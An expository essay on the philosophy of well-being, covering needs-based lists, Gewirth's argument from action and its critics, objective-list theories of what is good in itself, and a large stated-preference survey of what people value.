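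## Lists based on human need and on the conditions of acting

Most people would say that Omar needs his wheelchair, not just that he wants it. Several philosophers have tried to base an objective list on this difference between needing and wanting. If what people need doesn't depend on what they think or feel, a list of needs could apply even to contented people who ask for nothing.

### How needing differs from wanting

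In 1700, a sailor with scurvy needed vitamin C, although nobody had heard of it. He may have wanted rum because he believed it would cure him, but he did not need it as a cure, because rum does nothing for scurvy. According to the English philosopher David Wiggins, a person can want something for a property they merely believe it has, but can need it for that property only if it really has it.

What people want also depends on how they think of it. Vitamin C and ascorbic acid are the same substance, so anyone who needs one needs the other. But a shopper may want juice with vitamin C and refuse juice with ascorbic acid, because she thinks ascorbic acid is an industrial additive.

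A need can be independent of opinion and still be trivial, as when a smoker needs a match to light his cigarette. *To Have a Need* (Colton 2023) calls this a goal need and distinguishes it from a welfare need, which is for something that promotes a certain minimum quality of life. The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1965 that any claim of need is incomplete until we know the purpose, so the only interesting questions are about purposes. Wiggins replied that in some claims the meaning of "need" already includes the purpose of avoiding harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of a baby who needs a clean diaper, where it would be bizarre to ask what the diaper is needed for.

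Wiggins seems right about how people talk. But Barry could reply that people who disagree about what counts as harm will also disagree about what anyone needs.

### Wiggins's definition

Wiggins defines this absolute kind of need in terms of how the future could realistically go. In Colton's summary, a person needs something if they have it in every realistic future in which they escape harm, and there is at least one such future. The limits on what is realistic include the laws of nature, the state of technology and social norms. A barefoot man needs money for shoes, even though he could steal a pair, because Wiggins excludes futures that depend on unacceptable conduct.

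Wiggins gives the most moral weight to what he calls vital needs. These needs would cause serious harm if unmet, are hard to change, and have hardly any substitutes that would meet them. A diabetic's need for insulin is a clear example.

Colton objects that the definition excludes things people plainly need. If you woke up in the desert at sunset, wearing shorts and a T-shirt, you would say you needed a campfire, warm clothes, or a dune buggy to drive to safety. But you could survive with any one of these and without the others, so on Wiggins's definition you need none of them in particular, only something that will keep you warm or take you to safety. Colton prefers to say, roughly, that you need a thing if your life would go worse in a certain way without it than with it.

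This is a fair criticism of Wiggins's view as an account of the ordinary word "need". But his result is useful for drawing up a list for all human beings, because it explains why the list should include warmth but not campfires.

Another of Colton's objections matters more for lists. A cyclist without a helmet will probably get home safely, so there are realistic futures in which she escapes harm without one, and by Wiggins's definition she doesn't need it. Many things on lists of needs, such as safe workplaces, protect against harms that might never happen. Colton therefore adds a second definition, by which people can need whatever makes them safer.

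Neither philosopher's definition settles how well a life must go before the person counts as unharmed. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that people need whatever they require to flourish, while others set the level at a minimally decent life, or at bare survival as a person. Colton thinks the ordinary standard is a life that is going well. We may ask a friend what is missing if she says that things are only all right, but not if she says that they are going well. Two people who agree on the definition and on all the medical facts could therefore still write lists of very different lengths. A list based on survival might stop at food, water, warmth and safety, while one based on Colton's standard would probably include friends.

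### Health and autonomy

Doyal and Gough (1991), in *A theory of human need*, set the level by what people can do. They hold that a person suffers serious harm when something badly impairs their pursuit of the goals they value. People pursue most of their goals alongside others, so the chapter *Physical Health and Autonomy* describes serious harm as a "fundamental and sustained impairment of social participation". Someone who can't leave the house is harmed in this sense, even if they are cheerful.

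Doyal and Gough argue that everyone has two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, whatever their goals and wherever they live. By autonomy they mean the mental competence to deliberate and choose.

This list works well for some of the counterexamples to Rawls's list, because it doesn't assume that everyone wants a larger income. The monk has to be healthy enough to work and pray, and he has to understand a vow to make it sincerely. The communalist has to be healthy enough to help his neighbours.

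The two basic needs are too general to guide a health ministry, so Doyal and Gough add a longer list of "intermediate" needs:

- clean water and a nourishing diet;
- protective housing;
- safe conditions at work;
- surroundings free of serious physical hazards;
- suitable health care;
- a secure childhood;
- close relationships with other people;
- physical safety;
- economic security;
- appropriate education;
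- safe contraception and childbirth.

Doyal and Gough include needs such as close relationships on their list because these contribute to health or autonomy, and research can test whether they do. If children who grew up without close relationships turned out to be as healthy and as able to make decisions as other children, that would be a reason to remove close relationships from the list. Doyal and Gough also propose statistical indicators for comparing how well different countries meet the needs.

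### One need, many ways of meeting it

Doyal and Gough separate universal needs from "satisfiers", the particular things that meet a need in a particular place. They can therefore keep a universal list and still accept a Bedouin herder's claim that he needs camels and a New York office worker's claim that she needs a reliable subway. Similarly, an Inuit family and a family in a malarial region both need protective housing, though the Inuit family needs it to keep out the cold and the other family needs it to keep out mosquitoes.

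The same distinction helps answer the suspicion that a need is only a want that people have come to expect to satisfy. Hardly anyone needed the internet in 1985. A jobseeker needs it now where employers accept applications only online, but as a new means to economic security, which people already needed.

The British philosopher Kate Soper doubted that a theory of this kind could be both uncontroversial and useful. In *A Theory of Human Need*, she points out that relativists don't deny that everyone needs to avoid serious harm, but they object when somebody claims to know exactly what people must have to avoid it. A more abstract list will offend fewer people but give policymakers less help.

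The intermediate needs are meant to avoid this dilemma, and some do so better than others. Doctors can measure how much contamination in drinking water makes people ill, and the answer is much the same in Lagos and in Oslo. "Appropriate" education is harder to measure. In a village where girls marry at fifteen and nobody expects them to read, a girl may need no schooling if her education only has to prepare her for the life around her. The standard of harm then shrinks to fit her circumstances, much as an adaptive preference does. If her education must also prepare her for other lives, she is badly deprived.

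The second reading is closer to what Doyal and Gough intend, since they want people to be able to take part in any form of life and count autonomy as a basic need. But to apply it, they have to decide which other lives should be open to her, and they can't settle that by studying how illiteracy affects village life.

David Miller, another political philosopher, distinguishes basic needs, which a person must meet to live decently in any society, from societal needs, which depend on a particular society's norms. Literacy is a societal need wherever technology is advanced. He thinks societal needs are still objective, and they are in the sense that an outsider can discover them. But if the village's norms say that a wife can live decently without reading, then on Miller's account she has no societal need to learn to.

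Somebody therefore has to judge what is appropriate, and that gives them power. Doyal, in *Thinking about Human Need*, accepts that self-appointed authorities have long justified their power by claiming to know what others need. He thinks many people have wrongly concluded from this that nobody can have objective knowledge of needs. Past abuses are a good reason to give the people concerned a say, but they don't show that a need such as clean water is only a matter of opinion.

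Even an accurate list of needs may not settle what to provide. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars choosing between exercise equipment, which would improve their health, and an extension to their library. They need the exercise and merely want the books, but they care more about the books. Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that others ought to provide the equipment instead of the extension. He is surely right if the scholars are in reasonable health, but his example would be less persuasive if they were starving and the choice were between food and books.

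### Gewirth's argument from action

Suppose everyone agreed on the list. It still wouldn't follow that other people have to help someone in need, or even leave her alone. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to prove that they do, starting only from the fact that people act for purposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that he asks what an agent, meaning anyone who acts for a purpose, must accept from her own point of view if she is to be consistent. The argument runs as follows:

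1. I am acting for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth achieving. Even a burglar thinks this of his burglary.
3. I can't generally succeed in what I do without freedom and well-being, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
4. I must therefore have freedom and well-being.
5. Other people ought not to take them from me, so I have a right to them.
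6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. All agents therefore have the same right.

Gewirth defines freedom as controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced and informed choice. He divides well-being into three levels. Basic well-being covers what people need to act at all, such as life, health, food and shelter. "Nonsubtractive" well-being covers what keeps their abilities from shrinking, such as not being robbed or lied to. "Additive" well-being covers what increases their abilities, including education, self-esteem, income and wealth.

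The right in step 5 is only "prudential", meaning that the agent claims it to protect her own interests. Gewirth says in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* that it becomes a moral right only when she grants it to everyone else. Step 6 requires her to do so. If the burglar says he has the right because he is clever, he must accept that he would lose it if he became stupid. But even then he would be an agent with purposes, so by steps 1 to 5 he would still have to claim it.

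Gewirth calls his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires people to respect the freedom and well-being of those their actions affect, as well as their own, and to help those who can't secure these goods for themselves when they can do so without comparable loss to themselves. He is trying to show that every rational agent must accept this principle, rather than that it is true whatever anyone thinks. If he succeeded, no rational person could consistently reject it, which is a stronger result than Rawls's reasonable agreement.

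The first four steps are more convincing for some goods than for others. Anyone who acts has to be alive and able to choose. But additive well-being includes income, and the monk can pursue his purposes well without it. Gewirth describes what agents generally need to succeed, so he has the same difficulty with exceptions as Rawls had with plans of life.

### From "I need this" to "I have a right to it"

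Most of the dispute is about step 5. Pomona College's teaching handout *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) sets out Gewirth's defence of this step as a proof by contradiction. If I deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone, then they may take them from me, and so I may end up without them. This contradicts step 4, where I accepted that I must have them.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams criticises a simplified version of the argument. He agrees that people who act want not to be frustrated, and so want freedom, though not unlimited freedom. He doesn't agree that they must think whatever they pursue is good, because calling something good goes beyond wanting it. But he allows that a person may have to regard her own freedom as good for her. He rejects the next step for three reasons.

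First, I can accept that your demand to be left alone is as rational for you as mine is for me, and still have no reason to comply with yours. Second, if wanting freedom entitles me to forbid others to interfere with it, then wanting my particular projects to succeed should entitle me to forbid interference with them too, and nobody thinks it does. Third, Williams asks, "why must I prescribe any rule?" If a legal system has no rule against something, we can take that as permission, but where there is no law at all, the lack of a rule doesn't imply permission. A castaway who hides her food from the other survivors neither permits them to take it nor claims a right to it.

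The third objection applies directly to the proof by contradiction. I can refuse to say that others ought to leave me alone without saying that they may interfere, because I may not be making rules for them at all.

In *Williams' False Dilemma*, Deryck Beyleveld, a legal philosopher who has defended Gewirth for decades, replies to all three objections. He says Gewirth starts from a principle about action, not from what agents want. On his reading, anyone who understands what it is to act must accept that a person who pursues an end ought to take the necessary means to it or give up the end. An agent could drop any particular project and still be an agent, but she ought to defend her freedom and well-being for as long as she has any ends, because they are means to nearly all of them.

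This answers the second objection well. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) also defends Gewirth's focus on general goods, arguing that prudent people have to identify with the role of an agent in general, not just with that of a carpenter or a book collector. Needs would then be relative to a role again, as they are for Rawls. A dying mathematician who cares only about finishing one proof might not see why she should take on the role of an agent in general.

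Beyleveld answers the third objection by saying that an agent can regard interference with her freedom as required, permitted, forbidden, or none of these. Since she ought to oppose it, he argues, she can consistently regard it only as forbidden. But a person can be obliged to oppose something that others are not forbidden to do. A goalkeeper ought to oppose every shot at his goal, yet he doesn't think that the other team is forbidden to shoot.

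Beyleveld could say that a goalkeeper chooses to play and can stop, whereas nobody can act without being an agent. My reason to defend my own freedom would then be inescapable, but it still wouldn't be a reason to defend anyone else's.

Beyleveld replies to the first objection that two agents, Albert and Brenda, have the same reason for defending themselves, not just similar ones, because the reason is that they are agents. Albert must therefore accept that Brenda's will has supreme authority over what she does with her person, and he would deny this by interfering with her. This reply doesn't answer Williams's objection on either reading of "authority". If the word means only that Brenda's own aims determine what she has reason to do, Albert can accept her authority and still interfere. If it means that other people must not override her will, Beyleveld has assumed the right he set out to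 prove.

Researchers have also checked Gewirth's argument by computer. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) translates it into a formal language for Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies proofs. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), the researchers found and repaired some minor faults in the argument. The check shows that the conclusion follows from the premises and definitions they entered, so a follower of Williams can accept the proof but reject a premise or definition. The first paper also discusses a proposal by a researcher, Kornai, to build Gewirth's principle into advanced AI systems, which would logically bind them to respect people's rights. If Williams is right, the designers would have to supply the moral premise themselves, because an AI system could not derive it just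 from having purposes.

In *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, Beyleveld (2011) gives a more modest argument that avoids step 5. He combines the early steps, according to which agents need freedom and well-being, with the belief that human beings are equal in dignity and rights. People who accept both, he argues, must interpret human rights in a way that fits Gewirth's principle. An egoist can avoid this conclusion by rejecting equality. But a government that has signed a declaration of equal human rights would contradict itself if it treated clean drinking water as a luxury for some of its citizens.

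## Lists of what is good in itself

Clean water belongs on any list of human needs, but it isn't good in itself. As Heathwood explains in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, it makes people better off by causing other things that are good for them more directly. Most of Rawls's primary goods are likewise means to other goods. Several philosophers have tried instead to list the things that are good for a person in themselves. If such a list held for everyone, it could help to show whether the teacher leads a better life than the friar, a comparison Rawls never meant his list to support.

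### Four lists

The legal philosopher John Finnis set out seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). According to *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020), he regards them as the most fundamental reasons for action, from which all practical deliberation starts. Parfit gave his sample list in 1984, without endorsing it. James Griffin published his own list in *Well-Being* (1986), and Fletcher proposed six goods in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013).

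| Kind of good | Finnis | Parfit | Griffin | Fletcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Sociability, or friendship | Having children and being a good parent | Deep personal relations | Friendship |
| Activity | Play | Rational activity, developing one's abilities | Accomplishment | Achievement |
| Knowledge | Knowledge | Knowledge | Understanding | |
| Beauty | Aesthetic experience | Awareness of true beauty | | |
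| Pleasure | | | Enjoyment | Pleasure, happiness |
| Directing one's life | Practical reasonableness | | Autonomy, liberty | |
| Moral character | | Moral goodness | | Virtue |
| Life and health | Life | | Basic capabilities | |
| Other | Religion | | | Self-respect |

Only the first two rows have an entry from all four lists. The second row is a loose grouping, since play, such as a family game of charades, need not involve much achievement. The lists agree most clearly on close relationships, but even there Parfit's sample mentions parenthood rather than friendship.

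Some of the differences come partly from how the goods are grouped and counted. *Vignettes of insight* reports that Finnis now treats play and beauty as parts of two other goods, knowledge and excellence in performance. Fletcher suggests that listing knowledge separately might count the same benefit twice. When knowledge seems good for someone, he says, she has achieved her aim of finding something out or exercised an intellectual virtue. But a driver might happen to hear on the radio that whales descend from land animals, without trying to find out or exercising any such virtue. Anyone who thinks she is slightly better off for knowing it has a reason to list knowledge separately.

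Other differences are real disagreements. If a dying man spends his last week laughing at old comedies, Fletcher can say that the pleasure was good for him, but Finnis, whose list omits pleasure, has to find some other good in it, such as play. A lifelong atheist can have everything on Fletcher's list, but she may lack religion, which is on Finnis's, although he understands it broadly enough to include any serious questioning about ultimate ends.

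Fletcher's list of things that are good in themselves includes self-respect, which Rawls valued because people need it to carry out their plans.

None of the four lists includes weights for its goods. Fletcher leaves open whether his goods matter equally and whether a life must contain some of each to be good. He also covers only what makes a life better, and leaves what makes it worse for separate treatment. So we can't yet use his list to rank a lonely novelist's life against a sociable idler's, and it faces the same weighting problem as Rawls's index.

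### Which things are good, and why

Fletcher separates two questions that theories of well-being try to answer, adapting a distinction drawn by the philosopher Roger Crisp. An enumerative theory specifies which things are good for people, while an explanatory theory specifies what makes them good. Fletcher compares this to the difference between the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, and the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them.

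On this division, hedonism is a list with one item. It implies that pleasure is good even for an ascetic who avoids it because he fears it will corrupt his soul, so, like a list containing knowledge, it doesn't depend on his approval. A desire theory explains why things are good, but which things are good depends on what each person desires. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* classes Rawls as a desire theorist, so he explains what makes something good for a person without listing ultimate goods. Many list theorists give a list but don't explain why the items on it are good.

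Parfit illustrates the disagreement with the example of deception. A desire theorist thinks being deceived is bad for people because they don't want it, while a list theorist thinks people don't want it because it is bad for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the second explanation more plausible, on the grounds that someone wants to write a great novel because she thinks it is worth doing.

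Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, distinguish subjective theories from objective ones by the role they give to attitudes that have no justification and need none, such as preferring raspberry jam to apricot. If such likings can make things good for a person, the theory is subjective. This test is more useful than asking whether a theory mentions attitudes at all, because a list theorist can say that friendship involves affection without holding that affection is what makes friendship good.

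### The charge that a list is a heap

If nothing explains why the items are good, a list can look like a collection of things philosophers happen to admire. A critic may ask why it includes knowledge and not punctuality. Scanlon thinks that good personal relations and success in one's rational aims make a life better, but he denies that this is a theory, because a theory would have to explain what these goods have in common.

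Fletcher replies that all explanation stops somewhere. Hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good, and desire theorists have the same trouble explaining why it is good to get what one wants. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, adds that nothing in the concept of well-being favours a theory with a single good.

This is a fair defence of listing several goods, but it doesn't help anyone choose which ones to list. The hedonist makes one unexplained claim and uses it to settle every case. To find out whether gardening is good for Maria, the hedonist asks how much pleasure it gives her. A list theorist with six unexplained goods has to defend each one separately, and also defend leaving out a seventh.

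Fletcher offers a way to test whether something belongs on his list. Two sisters, Ruth and Ellen, might have the same amount of everything on it, except that Ruth, who lives near the sea, sees its beauty and Ellen doesn't. If that seems to make Ruth's life better for her, it is some evidence for adding aesthetic appreciation to the list. Conversely, if an extra friendship seemed to make no difference to how well off Ruth was, that would be evidence for taking friendship off.

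The test is harder to carry out than it sounds. Since pleasure is already on the list, Ellen must get as much pleasure from something else as Ruth gets from the sea, and people imagining the case may forget this. They may also be thinking of something useful that comes with the view, such as a daily walk. Fletcher accepts that the results are only evidence that could be overturned. He hasn't yet run the test on autonomy, love, freedom or beauty, so his six goods are a starting point.

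### Goods that leave a person cold

In 1986 the American philosopher Peter Railton raised a different objection. He argued that whatever is good in itself for a person must connect with what she would find to some degree attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. A view that denied this, he wrote, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

Suppose that Martin, who is retired, has learned Latin to please his daughter. He reads it well but feels nothing. If knowledge is on the list, his Latin makes his life better. Railton's condition allows that conclusion if Martin is depressed and would enjoy Latin once he recovered, but not if he fully understands what Latin has to offer and would never care about it. Primary goods don't face this objection, because a means can be useful without being attractive. Martin's pension is useful to him because it pays for his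 heating, even if he finds it as dull as Latin.

*Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* (2023, in print 2025) argues that hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists should all accept some version of Railton's condition. In the version it defends, a thing benefits a person only if she has some positive emotional stance connected with it. This could be a problem for desire theories as well as lists, because someone can want a thing out of duty, get it, and feel nothing about it.

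Arneson rejects the requirement that a person must have a positive attitude towards something for it to benefit them. He gave up his earlier preference-based account of welfare for an objective list, partly because preferences can adapt to bad conditions or rest on false beliefs. His example is Samantha, who deeply loves someone and is loved in return, but has no positive attitude towards this part of her life. Arneson thinks the love benefits her anyway.

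Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, replies that Samantha can't love anyone unless she somehow endorses the relationship. This seems too hasty, since a woman who believes that earthly attachments distract her from God may love her husband and wish that she didn't. Her case is a good reason to doubt that people must approve of whatever benefits them. It is less damaging to Railton, because she is plainly not indifferent to her husband. Arneson's position is less appealing in the harder case of Martin's Latin.

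Another reply loosens the connection between benefit and attitude without dropping it. In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, Lin argues that theories which demand too much psychological sophistication are false of newborn babies, and that we should therefore think they are false of adults too. A newborn can enjoy being held, but she can't judge whether this is a worthwhile part of her life. If it benefits her anyway, benefits don't require endorsement, though they might still require enjoyment. The step from babies to adults assumes that one theory of well-being fits both, which some philosophers deny.

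The requirement could also apply to whole lives instead of to each good. On that view, Martin's Latin can do him some good as long as he cares about other things, but a life in which nothing appealed to him couldn't be good for him.

Fletcher's solution is to list only goods that already contain favourable attitudes. Nobody can have a friend without feeling affection, or achieve something without having aimed at it, and he thinks the same is true of the other four goods. Reichlin objects that wanting a friend to be happy is different from wanting friendship. A hermit might become fond of a neighbour while wishing he had been left alone. But the hermit does care about his neighbour, so the friendship isn't alien to him the way Martin's Latin is to Martin.

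This solution restricts what can go on the list. A person can be healthy, or know the date of a battle, without having any attitude towards it. Fletcher therefore cannot include health, which Reichlin counts as good in itself, or knowledge as such. Someone who is more confident about the value of health than about Railton's condition will think Fletcher has conceded too much.

As a compromise, Parfit suggests that what is good for people may be to have knowledge, mutual love and the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them. Having these things and wanting them could be valuable together even if neither has much value alone. Heathwood finds such hybrid theories promising but isn't sure that they capture Railton's thought. They also imply, harshly, that if Rawls's grass-counter loves counting grass and cares about nothing else, almost nothing in his life is good for him.

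A list theorist who accepts that some people don't care about certain goods isn't committed to forcing those goods on them. As Fletcher points out, the fact that something is good for you doesn't imply that others may force it on you. This applies to parents, governments and the designers of AI systems.

### Self-evidence, human nature and reflection

Finnis holds that the basic goods are self-evident. As *Vignettes of insight* explains, nobody can prove that a good is basic, because a proof would have to start from something more basic. A teacher can only help a student see it. The article goes back over everyday experiences in which a person wonders about something, finds out, and realises that finding out was worthwhile.

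Finnis also has an argument against sceptics about the value of knowledge. Someone who seriously asserts that knowledge isn't worth having seems to think that this truth, at least, is worth knowing. But she might think it worth stating only to save other people from wasting their time, and the argument has no obvious counterpart for play or religion.

Self-evidence is hard to use when people disagree about what belongs on the list. Carroll (2006), in *On Scepticism, Neutrality and the Social Contract*, imagines one person who holds as a basic principle that it is wrong to wear any colour but black, and another who holds that it is wrong to wear the colour of one's own skin. Neither has a further reason to offer, so Carroll concludes that there is no basis for choosing between them. The same could be said of the disagreement between Finnis, who includes religion on his list, and Fletcher,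 who doesn't.

Carroll's conclusion is too sweeping. Even a principle with no supporting argument can have implausible consequences, and people can give it up when they notice them. But Finnis's case shows the limits of self-evidence. He originally presented his seven goods as equally fundamental, with none reducible to another, and later absorbed two of them into others. He can say that self-evident truths needn't be obvious and that he has come to see them better, but then readers need some way to check what he believes he has seen.

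The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka explains why certain things belong on the list. His theory, perfectionism, holds that they are good because they develop human nature to a high degree. If acquiring knowledge is part of human nature, knowledge belongs on the list, while punctuality presumably doesn't. This shared basis answers the objection that the items on the list are unrelated.

Human nature might also explain what makes something good for a particular person. William Lauinger gives the example of a friend who defends you when others belittle you behind your back. Because this is an instance of friendship, a list theorist seems committed to saying that it benefits you, even if it never affects your life. Lauinger thinks list theorists can avoid this conclusion only by adding that a thing benefits you when it exercises or develops your own capacities. Reichlin accepts that you benefit,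 because your friend's loyalty keeps the friendship genuine.

Perfectionism has difficulties of its own. Perfectionists have to decide which parts of human nature count, and cruelty was already a problem for Nussbaum's Aristotelian test. Pleasure fits the theory badly, since lying in a warm bath is good whether or not it perfects anything. Being an excellent human being also differs from having a good life, since a soldier who dies bravely at twenty may be excellent without having had much of a life. Hurka himself has revived an argument by the English philosopher G. E. Moore that "good for someone" adds nothing to "good". If he is right, perfectionism explains why knowledge is good but not why it is good for the person who has it.

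Griffin relies on reflection about how people live. Suppose a man who has lived for day-to-day pleasures gets to know a woman who has spent thirty years building a school, and he wonders whether she has something he lacks. To find out, he has to separate her accomplishment from her fame, her salary and her pride in the school, and ask whether accomplishment alone would make his own life better. If he decides that it would, he has a reason to put accomplishment on a list that applies to other people too.

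This is the most useful of the three grounds, because it lets people give reasons and change their minds. It is also hard to avoid, since a perfectionist who leaves cruelty out of human nature is judging that cruelty isn't worth developing. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about every theory of well-being, including those that use empirical evidence. Its weakness is that the man's judgement may depend on what his parents and teachers taught him to admire.

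### From "desired" to "desirable"

Looking at what everybody wants does not avoid this difficulty. People desire revenge, for example, which shows only that it *can* be desired. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. Critics have long replied that "visible" means "able to be seen", whereas "desirable" means "worth desiring".

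Sidgwick corrected Mill by defining a person's good as what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason. Reichlin starts from this definition and tries to give desirability some content that people can check. He holds that something is desirable if and only if it meets five conditions:

1. Most people desire it most of the time.
2. Most people who have it welcome it, even if they didn't want it beforehand.
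3. The satisfaction it gives is lasting.
4. People who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it.
5. People miss it deeply when they lose it.

On this account, widespread desire is evidence that something is good but doesn't make it good, and the evidence can be misleading. Many people want power over others, but Reichlin thinks it fails the third condition, because people who oppress others tend to lose love and friendship. His own list is friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health.

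Reichlin can also use the conditions to answer Railton. A shy man who doesn't want friends may feel alienated when someone tells him that friendship would be good for him, but he will probably come to value it once he has friends. Reichlin accepts that a few people never will, but says this doesn't make friendship any less good.

Reichlin's conditions improve on a simple count of desires, but they don't distinguish ends from means. Clean water meets all five conditions. Nearly everyone wants it, villagers who get a new well are glad of it for years, people who take their taps for granted can learn to appreciate them, and everyone misses water when the pipes fail. A decent income would probably meet them too. Reichlin argues that health is good in itself partly because people see its value clearly when they lose it, but people miss useful things just as badly. He could add that people must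 want the thing for its own sake, but he would then need a way to tell when they do, which the five conditions don't provide.

Another weakness of the fourth condition is that people can come to appreciate all sorts of things. Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, friends and career that don't appeal to you, and a pill that will gradually make you want them. If you took the pill and were later glad, your gladness would be poor evidence that the new life had been good for you all along. Upbringing can gradually shape what people want in a similar way.

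Reichlin also relies on convention when he says that collecting stamps can be a worthwhile achievement but counting blades of grass can't, because a goal must have "a recognizable place in human life". Stamp collecting didn't have such a place until enough people had taken it up.

### Whether agreement is evidence

Reichlin answers the charge of arbitrariness partly by pointing out how much the lists overlap. He claims that all of them include friendship or other close relationships, knowledge and achievement. This exaggerates, since Fletcher's list omits knowledge, but the overlap is considerable. Hedonists and desire theorists also try to show that their theories can accommodate these goods, which suggests that they too find them intuitively appealing.

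The agreement between Finnis, Parfit and Griffin is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently. All three taught philosophy or law at Oxford when they published their lists, within six years of one another, and Parfit had seen Griffin's manuscript while writing his own book. Universities reward knowledge, so it isn't surprising that all three listed it. Financial advisers might have drawn up a different list, and Broome admitted that he would rather be an academic with an academic's values.

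A belief can be true even if people hold it because of a shared upbringing. People learn at school that the earth goes round the sun, for example. But astronomers can check this without relying on what their teachers told them, whereas a philosopher who checks whether knowledge is good in itself has to use judgements that the same education helped to form.

The case for close relationships is better than the case for knowledge, because a wider variety of people value them. Hermits and monks are a partial exception, though many monks live in communities. Fletcher says that people who are asked what they ultimately want for themselves and their loved ones typically mention health, pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. He offers no survey to support this claim about what non-philosophers would say.

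## Surveys that ask people to choose between goods

A survey could check Fletcher's claim about what people ultimately want. Asking whether health, family, money and freedom matter wouldn't help much, because most people would say yes to all four. Economists therefore ask people to choose between a small gain in one thing and a small gain in another. They call the answer a stated preference because the choice is hypothetical.

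Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million such choices from 3,358 people in the United States for *What Do People Want?*. The respondents worked on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for online tasks. The survey covered 126 "aspects" of well-being, from the health of a person's children to how the person's income compares with that of people around them.

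### From a choice to a weight

Each respondent first rates aspects of their own life over the past year from 0 to 100. Suppose Nora gives 58 to her cultures and traditions being honoured and 68 to her family's happiness. On the next screen, she might choose between 8 more points of the first and 2 more points of the second, with everything else in her life unchanged. A computer sets the size of each change at random, between 1 and 8 points. About half the time both options are losses, and she picks the one she minds less. If the choice makes no sense to her, she can tick a box to say so.

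Suppose Nora takes the 2 points of family happiness. One point of it must then be worth more than four times as much to her as one point of honoured traditions. If she would also take 8 points for her traditions over 1 point for her family, the ratio is below eight. Economists call the worth of one more point its marginal utility, M. In the simplest version of the model, Nora chooses family happiness whenever

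M(family) × 2 > M(traditions) × 8

People misread questions and change their minds, so the full model only makes this choice more likely:

probability = Φ( ln[ (M(family) × 2) / (M(traditions) × 8) ] / σ )

Here ln is the natural logarithm, σ measures how erratic Nora's answers are, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If a point of family happiness is worth six times as much to her as a point of honoured traditions, the two sides of the comparison are 12 and 8. She then picks family happiness 66 per cent of the time if σ is 1, and 79 per cent of the time if σ is 0.5. The researchers estimate the values that fit everyone's answers, and consistent respondents count for more.

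Choices reveal only ratios between aspects, so Benjamin and colleagues set the average at 1 and report each aspect as a multiple of it. Their main estimates use the 896 respondents who completed enough follow-up surveys to cover all 126 aspects. These people made 574,282 choices, or about 640 each.

### Family, money and health

In slides for a talk with the same title, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2024) list the ten aspects with the highest values, and all ten concern people close to the respondent. The health of the respondent's children comes first, followed by the health of a spouse or partner, then the health of parents and siblings. The survival of the people who have mattered most to the respondent is fourth, and the ability to protect loved ones is ninth. Only parents' answers count towards the results about children.

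To see broader patterns, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 describe each aspect in two sentences, and a program then grouped aspects with similar descriptions. These are six of the groups:

| Group | Average value of one more point (average aspect = 1) |
|---|---|
| Family health and well-being | 4.17 |
| Love and relationships | 3.60 |
| Financial security | 2.70 |
| Sleep | 1.04 |
| Social justice | 0.24 |
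| Social trust | 0.21 |

Children's health has a value of 67, far above anything else, but the ranking is more reliable than the number. No single question can show a ratio of 67, because the largest contrast offered is 8 points against 1. The model estimates it from chains of choices (if A is worth eight times B, and B eight times C, then A is worth 64 times C) and from its assumption about errors. The number also depends on which other aspects are listed. Adding a dozen trivial ones would lower the average and so raise the figure for children's health, even if parents' preferences stayed the same.

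General measures such as happiness and life satisfaction score between about 1.6 and 2, well below the leading aspects of family, money and health. Benjamin and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on life satisfaction alone when measuring how well people are doing. Their evidence fits an earlier paper by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, which found that people usually, but not always, say they would choose the option they expect to make them happier.

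But the comparison puts life satisfaction at a slight disadvantage, because respondents must imagine that nothing else changes. A gain in satisfaction can't come from better health or a happier family. Nora might care a lot about having a satisfying life and still put little value on feeling more satisfied with exactly the life she has.

Knowledge ranks lower than philosophers' lists would suggest. When the researchers sorted the aspects by hand into fifteen groups, "being learned" came third from the bottom, above only status and national or global public goods. This supports the suspicion that academics list knowledge partly because they are academics. It doesn't show that most people think knowledge is unimportant, because marginal utility is the value of one more point, not of what people already have. Someone who can already read and look up whatever she likes may not be eager for more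 knowledge.

### Whether the answers can be trusted

Benjamin and colleagues checked whether their results depend on what respondents mean by a "point". They rescaled each aspect by how widely people's ratings of it vary, and the order hardly changed (a correlation of 0.992, where 1 would mean the same order). They also asked people from the same pool to rate the aspects directly. The estimates from choices had a correlation of 0.84 with ratings of how important an aspect is, and 0.93 with ratings of how much the person would give up to get more of it. These checks make it unlikely that respondents were clicking at random or that the model distorted their answers.

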